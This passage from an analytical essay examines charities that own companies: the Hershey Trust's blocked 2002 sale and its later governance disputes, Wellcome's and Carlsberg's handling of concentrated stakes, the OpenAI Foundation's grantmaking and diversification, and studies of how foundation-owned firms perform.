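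A coincidence can look like an effect in a study of one company, so Klick and Sitkoff ran several checks. Shares in Cadbury, Tootsie Roll and the food company ConAgra also rose unusually on July 25, which suggests that something else may have lifted food shares that day. After they adjusted for this, Hershey's abnormal return fell only to 22.6%. They also measured Hershey's abnormal returns on 600 randomly chosen days. Compared with those, the returns after the announcement and the cancellation were still clearly unusual, but the drop after the injunction could have been chance.

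Klick and Sitkoff conclude that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, of which roughly $850 million belonged to the trust. These figures are probably too high, because they applied the 25.5% rise to the company's market value at the close on July 25, after the jump, instead of to the previous day's value of about $8.5 billion. Using the earlier value, the gain was about $2.2 billion, and the trust's 32% share of that was about $700 million. The trust still lost a great deal, and Wrigley's bid was higher than the market price used in both estimates.

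Klick and Sitkoff attribute the loss to agency costs, which arise when people who manage something for others do it less well than they could. They argue that trustees with more than three-quarters of the votes should already have made the company as valuable as a buyer could. But buyers also pay extra for other reasons, such as savings from combining two companies or their managers' wish to run a bigger one. Klick and Sitkoff accept that they cannot separate these explanations, but reply that the trustees could have collected the extra money whatever the buyer's reason for paying it. That reply is convincing about the trust's finances, but it does not prove that the trustees had run Hershey badly.

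### What share prices leave out

A share price measures what investors expect to receive, not workers' lost wages or the effect on a town of losing its largest employer. If a buyer can pay more because it plans to dismiss people, some of the shareholders' gain is money that workers would otherwise have earned, so society as a whole is not richer by that amount. The judge expected savings of this kind. Klick and Sitkoff's claim that blocking the sale reduced the welfare of society is therefore much weaker than their claim that it cost shareholders money.

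People in Hershey also cared about the company for reasons other than money. When Florida Trend's *Business Beat* asked August Memmi, a local township supervisor, about Klick's work, he said that residents' parents and grandparents had worked for Milton Hershey and that the town would lose part of its identity without the company.

Klick and Sitkoff acknowledge the town's interest but doubt that it was worth the cost. Their $850 million estimate comes to $67,000 for each of the town's 12,771 residents, or about $55,000 on the lower estimate. They suggest that the trust could have sold its shares and given the whole gain to the town, leaving everyone better off than without a sale. But the deed reserves the trust's income for the school, so the trustees could not simply have offered the town that deal. Residents had to choose between a company they knew and a buyer's promises, which would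 have been hard to enforce after the sale.

Keeping the company local did not save every job either. In February 2007 Hershey announced that it would close a third of its assembly lines, lay off 1,500 people, or 12% of its workforce, and open a factory in Mexico. Local newspapers estimated that the area could lose 3,000 jobs. Five years later Hershey closed the old factory that Zimmerman had expected a buyer to shut first, and moved production to a newer plant in the same town with several hundred fewer workers. The trust's votes could not protect the company from competition, but the campaign may still have preserved many jobs, because a different owner might have moved the work away altogether.

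### Whom the trust was bound to serve

Fisher told the courts that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, so trustees may not run one in a way that harms the public. The trustees answered that the public benefits from a charity when it achieves its purpose. In their view, nobody has a right to a job just because a charity owns the employer.

The deed supports the trustees. It requires the trust's income to be "exclusively devoted" to the school and gives the trustees full power over investments. It does not require them to keep the company, support the town or provide jobs. Ordinary trust law also forbids trustees from sacrificing their charity's interests for another good cause. Even Fisher's office conceded on appeal that the trust was imprudently concentrated in one company, and argued only that the trust did not need to sell within days or weeks.

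Opponents of the sale appealed to Milton Hershey's wider intentions. He had built the town, and the deed gives first preference to orphans from the three nearest counties. But it then gives preference to children from the rest of Pennsylvania, followed by the rest of the United States. The local preference is therefore better evidence of whom he wanted to educate than of a wish to protect the company's employees. He also considered selling the company more than once, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust*. The judge who granted the injunction had himself found three years earlier that the founders' dominant intent was to care for as many children as the income would permit.

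The trust was therefore bound to serve needy children, and the sale would have given it more money to do so, but the children might not have benefited. The school taught no more pupils at the start of 2005 than in 1963, although the trust's wealth had grown enormously, and Klick and Sitkoff concede that another $850 million would have made no difference to the school's daily running. The money would have helped only if the trustees had admitted more pupils or opened more schools. The trust had already found it hard to spend its money. In 1963 a court let it give $50 million towards a medical centre in Hershey, but in 1999 a court refused its request to spend $25 million a year on a research and teaching institute.

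The trust's concentration in Hershey stock has not ruined the school, as the trustees feared it might. Kurie puts the trust's assets at about $23 billion. Adjusted for a share split, Hershey's share price rose about fivefold between September 2002, when the trustees called off the sale, and June 2025, while the S&P 500 rose about sevenfold. Hershey's dividends would narrow that gap, but if the trust had sold to Wrigley, it would have started with more money and carried less risk.

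### The trust replaces Hershey's directors in 2007

The trust's new leaders soon showed they could be demanding owners. Its chairman by then was LeRoy Zimmerman, a former state attorney general who had advised opponents of the 2002 sale. (He is not the Zimmerman who testified, a former chief executive.) In October 2007 he publicly criticised the company's "unsatisfactory performance". He complained to its board that the share price had grown at half the rate of the S&P 500 since January 2002. Lenny announced his departure that month, and in November the trust replaced most of the company's directors.

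Like the Novo Nordisk Foundation in 2025, the trust was using its votes to improve sales and the share price, not to restrain the company. The layoffs had come eight months earlier, and the chairman's published complaints were about growth and returns.

The trust also promised to keep its controlling stake, which ended informal talks about a merger between Hershey and Cadbury. This decision may have cost shareholders money, since Cadbury would have given Hershey the international business it lacked. But the trust gave no reason connected with the children. Its chairman argued that Hershey could grow strongly while the trust kept control, and giving up control would have meant another fight with the state.

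### Pay, a golf course and two settlements

In 2011 Robert Reese, a former board member of the Hershey Trust, accused the trust of financial irregularities. He later withdrew the accusations, according to Nonprofit Issues' *New PA Attorney General Settles with Hershey Trust Trustees*, but the attorney general's office kept investigating. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Pa. Asks 3 Board Members to Resign From Hershey Trust* (2016) reports that the inquiry covered allegations of excessive pay and the purchase of a golf course with school money.

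The trust settled in May 2013. It paid no penalty and said the attorney general's office had confirmed there was no wrongdoing. The agreement set a director's basic pay at $30,000 a year, plus $4,500 for each board session longer than four hours. It also limited how many paid seats one person could hold in the Hershey organisations. Zimmerman had sat on three paying boards, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Settlement ends Hershey charity probe imposes rules on board* (2013).

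By early 2016 the attorney general's office was investigating whether the trust had broken that agreement. Leaks showed that the board had spent millions of dollars on lawyers to investigate itself, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attorney General Hershey Trust reach tentative deal* (2016). Two internal investigations cleared the trustees. In July the two sides reached a second settlement that limited trustees to ten years in office and capped their pay at $110,000, according to Reuters' *Hershey Trust Reform Deal Is Announced By Pennsylvania AG* (2016). Five of the longest-serving and best-paid board members agreed to leave within 18 months, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Kathleen Kane strikes latest deal to reform the Hershey School* (2016).

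Both settlements dealt with how the trustees treated the charity's money. Neither changed how the trust used its power over the chocolate company.

### An elected official as the outside check

These episodes show why charities, which have no shareholders to complain, need outside supervision. In 2006 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled that the school's alumni association could not sue the trustees, which left the attorney general as the main person who could hold them to account.

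Klick and Sitkoff object that an elected attorney general has little incentive to supervise charities well. The work wins few votes, so most attorneys general assign few lawyers to it, if any. When a case attracts public attention, the attorney general, who may hope to become governor, is tempted to do what local voters want, regardless of the charity's purpose.

Fisher's conduct fits the description. His office reportedly favoured diversification when it drew little public attention and opposed the sale once it became an election issue. He then ran television advertisements claiming to have saved more than 6,000 jobs in Hershey, but he lost the election. The sale threatened people who could vote in Pennsylvania, whereas the deed was meant to help children, who could not vote, and some of those who might have gained from a larger school lived in other states.

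Kurie, who grew up in Hershey, is more sympathetic to political pressure. He argues that a charity with this much power needs the trust of several groups, including workers and neighbours, and that the state acted in 2002 only because residents, journalists and former trustees demanded it. Many people in the town believed that a small circle of trustees was serving its own interests, and the later settlements suggest they had some reason to. But public pressure may also lead an official to enforce the wrong duty, as it did in 2002 when Fisher protected jobs rather than the school's investments.

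In 2016 the attorney general, Kathleen Kane, was under indictment for leaking secret grand jury information and lying about it, and she had lost her licence to practise law. The settlement still went ahead in her office's name. A court later convicted her and she resigned, according to Nonprofit Issues' *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School*. Klick and Sitkoff tentatively favour adding other supervisors with better incentives, such as donors who can sue or a stronger role for the federal tax agency.

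Outside investors also have reason to worry about this kind of supervision. The Financial Times article that Jones discusses treats it as a risk to shareholders, because an attorney general may side with the public against them. Outside investors owned about two-thirds of Hershey in 2002, so they bore about two-thirds of the loss, although nobody had accused them of breaking any duty. Klick and Sitkoff note that these investors bought their shares knowing that the trust had control, and presumably paid less for that reason.

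### Mondelez's two approaches

Mondelez, the company behind Oreo and Cadbury, offered $107 a share for Hershey in June 2016, or about $23 billion. Hershey's board said the offer gave it no basis for further talks. Hershey's shares still closed at $113.46, above the offer, because investors hoped for a higher one (Fortune, 2016). At the time of the bid, the trust was still negotiating with the attorney general's office about the trust's board. Mondelez gave up at the end of August, saying it saw "no actionable path forward toward an agreement" (Fortune, 2016).

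The trust's part in that refusal is not entirely clear. The company's board announced it, but Convenience Store News' *Hershey Rejects Mondelēz's Preliminary Takeover Bid* says the trust rejected the approach. The trust held about 80% of the votes, so it could have blocked a deal.

Mondelez tried to buy Hershey again in 2024. This time the trust itself rejected a preliminary offer as too low, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Hershey’s Main Owner Rejects Mondelez’s Offer as Too Low* (2024). A profit-minded owner might have refused for the same reason, so the refusal was not a sign of restraint. It suggests that the trustees might consider a higher price, although they would have to satisfy the 2002 law if the attorney general objected.

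The trust has been diversifying slowly by selling some of its shares. Its equity stake has fallen from 32% in 2002 to about 28%, but it still has nearly four-fifths of the votes because it has kept the Class B shares. The sales reduce its risk without provoking another fight over control. They also mean other shareholders would bear more of the cost if the trust ever put its purpose ahead of profit.

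### Did the trust ever make Hershey give up profit?

The closest Hershey has come to restraint is its managers' old habit of caution. Once they knew that the school depended on the company's dividends, they became wary of new methods that might put those payments at risk. After the Second World War, demand boomed and rivals expanded, but Milton Hershey's successor worried so much about swings in cocoa prices that he rationed the company's products and built silos for a huge reserve of beans. Klick and Sitkoff think this caution is partly why Hershey never built an international business like those of Mars or Nestlé.

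The company gave up profit in those years for the sake of the children's income, but its managers seem to have chosen to do so themselves. Michael D'Antonio, Milton Hershey's biographer, suggests that the trustees also pressed for consistent results over quick profits. If they did, they restrained the company only mildly. Favoring consistent results was also a poor way to help the school, because the trust could have had a steadier income by selling some shares and investing the money elsewhere.

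Plant closures are a clearer test, because workers' interests and profit conflict directly. The company announced the 2007 closures while the trust had the power to replace its directors. When the trust did so later that year, it asked for better performance but did not publicly demand that the plants stay open. Trustees may have argued for local jobs in private. The decision to build up the newer plant in Hershey is consistent with that, but modernising an existing site also made commercial sense.

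Child labour in cocoa is an even harder test for a charity devoted to needy children. Most of the world's cocoa comes from West Africa, where many children do dangerous work on farms. In 2001 Hershey and other chocolate companies signed an agreement, brokered by members of the US Congress, to end the worst forms of child labour in the industry by 2005. They missed that deadline and later ones. A survey for the US government estimated that 1.6 million children were working illegally or in hazardous conditions on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast and Ghana in 2018 and 2019. In 2012, after activists had campaigned against the company for years, Hershey promised to buy only independently certified cocoa by 2020.

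The most visible pressure on Hershey came from politicians, campaigners, retailers and a pension fund for Louisiana police officers that owned Hershey shares. The fund sued in Delaware to see the company's records on child labour, and in 2014 a judge allowed the case to proceed. The trust had far more power than the fund to get answers from managers, and could have used it privately. But the certification promise came after so much outside pressure that it is weak evidence of any pressure from the trust.

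The trustees could defend themselves as they did in 2002, by arguing that their duty is to the pupils of one school. By that argument, they may not give up the school's money for workers in Pennsylvania or for children on farms in Ghana. They could still act if abuses threatened the company's reputation and therefore its value, but an ordinary investor would have the same reason to act. Pennsylvania's 2002 law loosened this duty only for the local community. The trustees can fulfil the purpose set out in Milton Hershey's deed by collecting dividends, so the deed gives them little reason to restrain the company.

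## Do charitable owners keep their shares, sell them or give the money away?

A charity that depends on its company's dividends, as the Milton Hershey School does, can clash with the company even if it never asks the company to give up profit. The charity needs cash every year, but a growing company wants to spend its earnings on factories, research or acquisitions. Eldar and Ørberg note that a charitable owner may therefore prefer immediate dividends to reinvestment.

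The charity also takes a risk by keeping nearly all its money in one company. Suppose it has £100 million, £95 million of it in one company's shares, and spends £5 million a year. If the share price halves, the shares are worth £47.5 million and the charity has £52.5 million in all. Its usual spending is now 9.5% of its wealth instead of 5%, so it must cut its grants or use up what is left. A charity with only £5 million in the same company would have lost £2.5 million. The first charity would have gained far more if the price had doubled, but it cannot easily halve its commitments to researchers or pupils in a bad year.

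The Wellcome Trust in Britain dealt with this risk by selling its company. The Carlsberg Foundation in Denmark kept control and let its equity stake shrink.

### How the Wellcome Trust sold its drug company

When Henry Wellcome died in 1936, he was the sole owner of a drug company he had co-founded, and he left all the shares to the Wellcome Trust, a charity that pays for medical research. For the next 50 years the trust owned the whole company and had no other assets, according to The Independent's *Charity and company move along diverging routes*.

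In the 1980s Wellcome's trustees grew worried about having all the trust's money in one company (Counsell, 1993, *Wellcome sees shares plunge*). In February 1986 they listed the company on the stock market and sold about a fifth of it. A listing also suited the company, which could then use its shares to buy other businesses.

The first sale solved the problem only briefly. Investors had high hopes for Retrovir, the company's AIDS drug, and the company's shares more than tripled in the 15 months to February 1992. By then the Trust's stake made up about 95% of its income-producing assets, according to Wellcome Collection's *The Wellcome Trust International Share Offer Dossier*.

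The trustees wanted to sell more shares, but Wellcome's will did not allow it. They applied to the High Court, which can change the terms of a charitable gift. In April 1992 the court let them reduce their stake from 73.6% to as little as 25%, according to The Pharma Letter's *WELLCOME SELL-OFF SANCTIONED* (1992). Ten years later, a court stopped the Hershey trustees from making a sale that their deed appeared to permit.

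In July 1992 the Wellcome trustees cut their stake in the company from 73.6% to about 40%. They sold the shares for roughly £8 each, raising £2.3 billion, which they put into a broad range of investments. The following April, the Trust's remaining £2.4 billion holding lost £200 million in one day when the company's share price fell. If the Trust had kept its original stake, it would have lost about £370 million.

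Selling shares also gave the Trust more to spend, because the company paid small dividends. These equalled 3.2% of its share price, compared with 5% at Glaxo, a rival British drug company. In 1993 the Trust's remaining shares were worth about as much as it had raised by selling the others. Yet by 1995, when the Trust's income was nearly £300 million a year, barely a fifth of it came from the company.

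In January 1995 Glaxo offered £8.9 billion for Wellcome (The Pharma Letter, *Glaxo bids L8.9 billion to take over Wellcome*). The Wellcome Trust promised Glaxo its 39.5% stake unless Wellcome's managers could quickly give the Trust's adviser a good reason to refuse. The managers were furious (Stevenson, 1995, *Wellcome war with Trust heats up*). They had worked hard to make the 1992 sale a success, and there was a feeling that the Trust had broken the spirit of an agreement to keep at least 25% for the long term.

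Glaxo offered about £10 a share, in cash and its own shares, 49% more than the previous week's market price. The High Court again gave permission, and the Trust had £3.6 billion to invest, The Independent reported. The Trust was left with 4.7% of the merged company, Glaxo Wellcome, according to Guinness World Records' *Largest medical charity*. Glaxo Wellcome later became part of GlaxoSmithKline.

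The Trust might have made more by waiting, since Glaxo later paid about a quarter more per share than the Trust received in 1992. But the trustees could not have counted on a bid, and just before the offer the shares traded at £6.88, less than the Trust had sold them for.

The Trust has done very well since. Wellcome Trust's *Annual Financial Report* (2026) puts its investments at £39.9 billion in September 2025 and its charitable spending over the previous year at £1.9 billion, about 5% of its funds. The report gives an average return of 13.2% a year since 1985, but the early years overlap with the boom in Wellcome's own shares. The average return of 10.1% a year over the last 20 years is better evidence that a diversified charity can spend heavily and still grow.

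The Trust gave up its influence over the company. It lost its majority in 1992 and ended the company's independence in 1995. It could no longer use its votes to affect the price of Retrovir or the choice of diseases the company studied. That was a modest loss for a charity that wanted income for research, but a charity that controls a company to change how it behaves would lose its main means of doing so.

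### How the Carlsberg Foundation kept its votes

The Carlsberg Foundation could not follow Wellcome's example without changing its charter, which requires it to control the brewer. When Carlsberg merged with its rival Tuborg in 1970, the charter also began to require the Foundation to own at least 51% of the share capital, according to the Carlsberg Foundation's *Ownership of Carlsberg A/S* (2024).

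This rule made the company's growth depend on how much money the charity had. If Carlsberg wanted to raise 30 billion kroner by selling new shares, a foundation with exactly 51% would have to buy more than 15 billion kroner's worth to avoid falling below the minimum.

In April 2007 the Foundation applied to the Danish authorities to change the rule. It would keep at least 51% of the votes but would need only a little more than 25% of the capital. Povl Krogsgaard-Larsen, who chaired both the Foundation and the company, argued that Carlsberg had to be able to raise much more money to take part in the mergers then under way among brewers. According to Carlsberg (2007), the chief executive, Nils Andersen, said the company had no acquisition plans it couldn't already finance.

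A year later, Carlsberg and the Dutch brewer Heineken bought Scottish & Newcastle, a large British brewer, and divided it between them. Carlsberg already owned half of Baltic Beverages Holding, which brewed beer in Russia and eastern Europe, and now got the other half. It also got the French brewer Kronenbourg and businesses in Greece, China and Vietnam.

The deal cost Carlsberg about 57 billion kroner. The company raised 30.5 billion by offering shareholders one new share for each share they already had, at 400 kroner, 40% below the market price. It offered only B shares, which carry fewer votes than the A shares (Carlsberg, 2008). A foundation that started with 51% of the capital and bought none of the new shares would have finished with 25.5%, just above the new minimum.

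After the sale, investors other than the Foundation held 69.7% of the shares, judging by the free float in Carlsberg's *Financial statement as at 30 June 2008* (2008). The Foundation therefore had about 30%, which implies that it bought roughly a tenth of the new shares. Carlsberg then reduced its dividend from 6 kroner a share to 3.50, according to Brauwelt's *Carlsberg expects slower sales growth* (2009). If the Foundation began with 51%, these figures give the following estimate of its income from the brewer:

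| | Dividend for 2007 | Dividend for 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsberg shares | 76 million | 152 million |
| Foundation's equity stake | about 51% | about 30% |
| Dividend per share | 6 kroner | 3.50 kroner |
| Foundation's dividends | about 233 million kroner | about 162 million kroner |

The charity's income from Carlsberg therefore fell by nearly a third at first, and the share price dropped sharply in the financial crisis. Carlsberg has since left Russia, so it no longer has one of the main businesses it gained in the deal.

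Over a longer period, the Foundation's smaller share of a bigger company has paid it more in dividends. Carlsberg paid all its shareholders about 460 million kroner in dividends for 2007. In March 2024 it paid 3.6 billion, about half of its adjusted profit for the previous year (Carlsberg 2024). The total rose about eightfold, while the Foundation's equity stake fell by less than half, to 29%. Nobody can know how much Carlsberg would have paid without the acquisition, and some of the increase is inflation.

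The Foundation kept control throughout and still has about 76% of the votes. In 2013 it removed the minimum equity stake from its charter, so Carlsberg can now sell more shares to outside investors. The charter also requires the Foundation's board to uphold J.C. Jacobsen's wish that the breweries perfect the art of making beer "regardless of immediate profit". This gives the Foundation a reason other than income to keep its votes, although making good beer was Jacobsen's aim for the business rather than a charitable cause.

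Krogsgaard-Larsen's two positions make it hard to tell whose interests came first in 2007. The company benefited from being able to raise money, while the charity accepted a smaller share of future profits. By custom, all five of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at that time. The Foundation ended the custom in 2020, and since 2023 only two of its directors have sat on the company's board.

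The Carlsberg Foundation has also reduced its dependence on the brewer by building up other investments. In one recent year it received 700 million kroner in dividends from Carlsberg and earned 501 million from those investments, according to its *Annual reports and key figures*, so more than 40% of this income came from outside the brewer. The income allowed it to budget a record 900 million kroner for basic science.

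### When saving becomes hoarding

A foundation can build up other investments only by saving some of the income it could give away. Some saving protects future grants, but too much is hoarding, which is the usual way nonprofits drift from their missions.

In the 1982 Danish survey, 64.4% of foundations gave nothing away. Many of these may have been small and inactive, but that cannot easily explain why 78% of all the foundations' income was added to their capital. At most 22% could have gone to the causes they existed to support.

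Denmark's 1984 law did not set a percentage that foundations must give away, so regulators have to judge what is reasonable in each case. One foundation distributed only 6% of its surplus, and just 3 kroner of every 100 reached its stated purposes. The regulators rejected its excuse that the business needed the money. A foundation that owns all of a company's shares can hardly blame the company for paying it too little.

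In 2021, the Carlsberg Foundation changed its charter to require its board to consider each year whether it needs to save anything and, if so, how much. The directors can still hoard money, but they must decide to save it and can be asked to defend that decision.

In the United States, a private foundation must generally pay out about 5% of the value of its investments each year, whatever income they produce. Suppose a foundation has $1 billion in shares that pay a 2% dividend. It receives $20 million but must pay out $50 million, so it has to find another $30 million by selling shares or persuading the company to raise its dividend. If it sells shares every year, it may eventually lose control of the company.

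The American rule is therefore better than the Danish approach at getting money to charity, but worse at keeping a company under its foundation's control. Wellcome spends about 5% a year without such a rule, but spending at that rate is easier for a charity that can sell a little of everything it owns.

### The OpenAI Foundation's fortune and its grants

The 5% rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it is a public charity. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) describes unease about this among other charities, which cannot count on the foundation to give away any particular amount.

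The Foundation is the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. It had about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140.2 billion of this was in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion was in rights to more shares. That year it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or about 25 cents for every $1,000 it had in December.

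That comparison is unfair to the Foundation, which began 2025 with about $14 million and received its stake only on October 28. Five percent of $167 billion is about $8.4 billion, but a private foundation that had owned the stake for two months would have owed only about a sixth of that, or $1.4 billion, and would have had until the end of 2026 to pay.

The Foundation's giving has grown quickly since then. In March 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) set out plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the New York Times report. The payments still appear to fall short of $1.4 billion and are far below a full year's payout at 5% of the Foundation's wealth.

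OpenAI has also announced a $25 billion commitment to health, including open medical datasets and funding for scientists, and to "AI resilience", which Taylor compares to the cybersecurity industry that grew up to protect the internet. In January 2026, OpenAI declined to give The Chronicle of Philanthropy a timetable for spending the money. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take 25 years, whereas a private foundation of its size would have to pay out that much in about three years.

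Nearly all of the 2025 money came from a single $40.5 million round, which the Foundation announced in December for community groups working on AI literacy, civic life and economic opportunity, Fortune (2026) reported. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, called it "an embarrassingly small amount of money". Catherine Bracy, who campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, called the Foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program", whether it spends $50 million or $50 billion.

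One grant is some evidence that the Foundation is not buying goodwill. PICO California, a network of community and faith groups, belongs to the coalition that criticises OpenAI. It received $450,000 with only the usual charity limits on its advocacy, and it plans to stay in the coalition. One case is not conclusive, especially as other recipients may be more reluctant to criticise a funder whose grants could soon be much larger.

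The Foundation's best defence is that nobody can give away billions well within a few months. It has had to hire staff and choose priorities, and its nonprofit predecessor gave only $7.5 million in 2024. This defence will weaken over time. Mozilla's owner could justify taking little cash by arguing that the company's work is the charity's purpose, and OpenAI might say the same. But Eldar and Ørberg think the 2025 restructuring appears to move OpenAI towards the income-generating model, in which a charity should be judged largely by what it gives away.

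### Comparison with Novo Nordisk's owner

The Novo Nordisk Foundation awarded about $1.2 billion in grants in 2024, nearly 30 times what the OpenAI Foundation gave in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation has since largely closed that gap by approving $1 billion in eight months of 2026, a rate of $1.5 billion a year. It has yet to show that it can sustain this rate, whereas the Novo Nordisk Foundation has made large grants for many years.

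The two foundations also get their cash differently. Novo Nordisk is a mature company that pays dividends, so its owner can make grants without selling shares. The owner's investment company, Novo Holdings, also holds property, bonds and shares in other firms. Its *Annual Results 2025* puts its total investment return for the year at 5.8 billion kroner, or almost $900 million. In October 2025, Novo Nordisk's shares were worth less than half what they had been a year earlier.

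OpenAI is trying to raise up to $20 billion from investors and is probably not paying dividends. The Foundation started 2025 with only $14 million, so the money for its 2026 grants probably came either from selling shares or from OpenAI itself.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's board is not fully independent, because its chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also chairs Novo Nordisk's board. Critics quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy describe it as fully independent when they contrast the two foundations' governance. Their praise for the foundation's large and predictable grants is better supported.

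The OpenAI Foundation's giving looks smaller when compared with Wellcome's. Wellcome reports spending about $2.5 billion in 2024/25, although its wealth is less than a third of the OpenAI Foundation's. But most of Wellcome's money is in investments it can sell, while almost all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is a claim on one private company.

### Should the OpenAI Foundation sell some of its shares?

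The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is even more concentrated than Wellcome's was in 1992. If OpenAI's value halved, the Foundation's shares would fall from $140 billion to $70 billion. Its rights to more shares would probably lose more than half their value, because they pay out only if the share price rises more than tenfold. The Foundation can't spend the $26.8 billion attributed to those rights until then.

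The value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake can swing widely. In 2026, OpenAI cut the target valuation for its fundraising by at least $150 billion. If the Foundation still owns about a quarter of the shares, its portion of that cut is more than $37 billion, which well exceeds its entire $25 billion commitment. The coalition of critics wants the Foundation to diversify in case AI companies' valuations collapse.

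There is a good financial argument for waiting to sell. The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, when the whole company was valued at $500 billion. OpenAI now hopes for a valuation of $1.25 trillion. At that valuation, shares the Foundation could have sold for $10 billion in 2025 might be worth somewhat less than $25 billion, because OpenAI has since issued new shares. But the Wellcome trustees were right to sell shares to protect the research they funded, even though those shares later fetched more.

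A large sale would also be awkward for OpenAI because the Foundation would be selling shares while the company was seeking new money from many of the same investors. Most of the people deciding on a sale sit on both boards, so they would have to weigh the charity's financial safety against the company's fundraising. A stock market listing would make it easier for the Foundation to sell gradually.

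The Wellcome Trust had to give up control of its company to diversify, and the Carlsberg Foundation needs to keep its A shares for their votes. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the directors through its Class N shares.

Selling shares would also reduce the money the Foundation loses by restraining OpenAI. If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion on the shares it held at the end of 2025, or about $9 billion if it had already moved $50 billion into other investments.

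## Do foundation-owned companies behave differently on average?

Famous companies such as Novo Nordisk and Hershey may not be typical, so researchers have also compared large groups of foundation-owned companies with other firms. On average, the foundation-owned companies are about as profitable or more profitable, borrow less, and keep the same owner for longer. But no study has measured whether foundations make their companies give up profit for a charitable purpose.

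Steen Thomsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, has led most of this research. Much of it concerns Denmark, where foundations control a quarter of the 100 largest companies.

### Profitability and risk

Economists would normally expect foundations to be poor owners. A foundation's directors usually choose their own successors, and nobody can take over the company without their consent. They earn a fixed fee, so they gain little when the company does well. In Denmark the fee averaged about $13,600 a year, a third of what directors of other listed companies earned, according to Hansmann and Thomsen's *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2018).

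Danish companies have not done as badly as this theory predicts. Hansmann and Thomsen give these average returns on equity, meaning profit before interest and tax as a percentage of shareholders' equity:

| Years | Foundation-owned | Comparison companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1982–1992 | 11.4% | Family-owned 11.3%, many small owners 10.9% |
| 1995–2002 | 14.5% | Family-owned 12.4%, many small owners 9.1% |
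| 2003–2008 | 11.1% | All listed companies 12.7% |

The first two rows cover companies among Denmark's 300 and 1,000 largest. The last row compares 109 foundation-owned companies with every company on the Danish stock exchange. None of the differences is statistically significant, so chance could explain them. The foundation-owned companies' returns varied less in the last period, with a standard deviation of 18.7 percentage points against 27.0, which suggests they took fewer risks.

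Hansmann and Thomsen point out problems with these comparisons. Foreign companies often buy successful Danish firms, which then leave the Danish exchange, while foundations can refuse to sell. The comparison group therefore loses some of its best members. A high return can also mean that a company is short of capital. Suppose two equally large projects would return 15% and 8%, and capital costs 6%. A company that can afford only the first project earns 15% on its investment. A rival that takes on both earns an average of 11.5% but makes more money. The comparison also depends on size, since small foundation-owned companies tend to be less profitable than their peers and large ones more profitable.

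In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, Schröder and Thomsen (2025) compared 296 listed companies worldwide from 2001 to 2020. In 97 of them, a foundation was the largest owner and had at least 20% of the votes. The researchers matched these with family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industry. The foundation-owned companies earned 12.1% on their assets before interest, tax and depreciation, compared with 10.0% for the others. After adjusting for differences such as debt, age and growth, Schröder and Thomsen put the gap at 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points.

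Investors also valued the foundation-owned companies more highly. Their average Tobin's q was 1.63, compared with 1.32 for the others. Tobin's q is the market value of a company's shares plus its debt, divided by the value of its assets in its accounts. The valuations of foundation-owned companies held up better after the 2008 financial crisis.

Schröder and Thomsen conclude that foundation ownership is financially competitive, but do not claim it is better in general. Nine foundations and similar bodies, including the Carlsberg Foundation and the Lundbeck Foundation, paid for the study, and Thomsen also had support from the Novo Nordisk Foundation. These funders have an interest in research that finds their form of ownership works well.

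Klick and Sitkoff's study of the blocked Hershey sale suggests that charitable owners can be costly for shareholders. Hansmann and Thomsen object that the study covers one event at one company, whose shares beat the American market over the surrounding four years. This is a fair reason not to generalise from Hershey, but it does not refute the finding that shareholders lost money when the sale fell through.

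### Survival and length of ownership

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) is the most detailed Danish study of long-term ownership. The researchers followed 394 foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other limited companies. Most of the others were much smaller, so the researchers also compared the foundation-owned companies separately with large companies and with family firms.

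Foundations changed their stakes less than other owners did. After adjusting for size and other differences, the standard deviation of the largest owner's percentage stake over the decade was 3.5 percentage points lower at foundation-owned companies than at others, and 2.6 points lower than at family firms. Foundation-owned companies were also less likely to close or disappear in a merger, though no less likely than family firms.

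Foundation-owned companies also relied less on debt. Shareholders' equity financed 52% of their assets, compared with 42% at other companies. A company with less debt can survive larger losses, and a foundation has good reason to want this when most of its wealth is in one business. The foundation may also have little choice, because it could lose control if the company sold new shares to outsiders.

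A foundation-owned company had about a 30% chance of surviving beyond the age of 40, compared with about 10% for other companies. But founders typically hand a company to a foundation late in life, perhaps 30 years after starting it, so the company has usually survived for decades by then. Suppose 100 companies start and 80 fail within 30 years. If the founders of five survivors then set up foundations, all five foundation-owned companies will have reached the age of 30, compared with only 15 of the other 95, even though the foundations did nothing to help them reach it.

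Thomsen and colleagues partly avoid this problem by looking only at companies that had survived to age 30. By age 60, about 80% of the ordinary companies had disappeared, compared with only 30% of the foundation-owned ones. This is better evidence that foundations help companies last, although founders may have set up foundations for companies that were already stronger than other 30-year-old firms.

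Foundations can be stable owners without tolerating failure. Managers left foundation-owned companies less often in general, but a loss-making year increased departures more there than at family firms. Replacing a manager may be easier for a foundation than for a family whose members run the business.

### Employees and research spending

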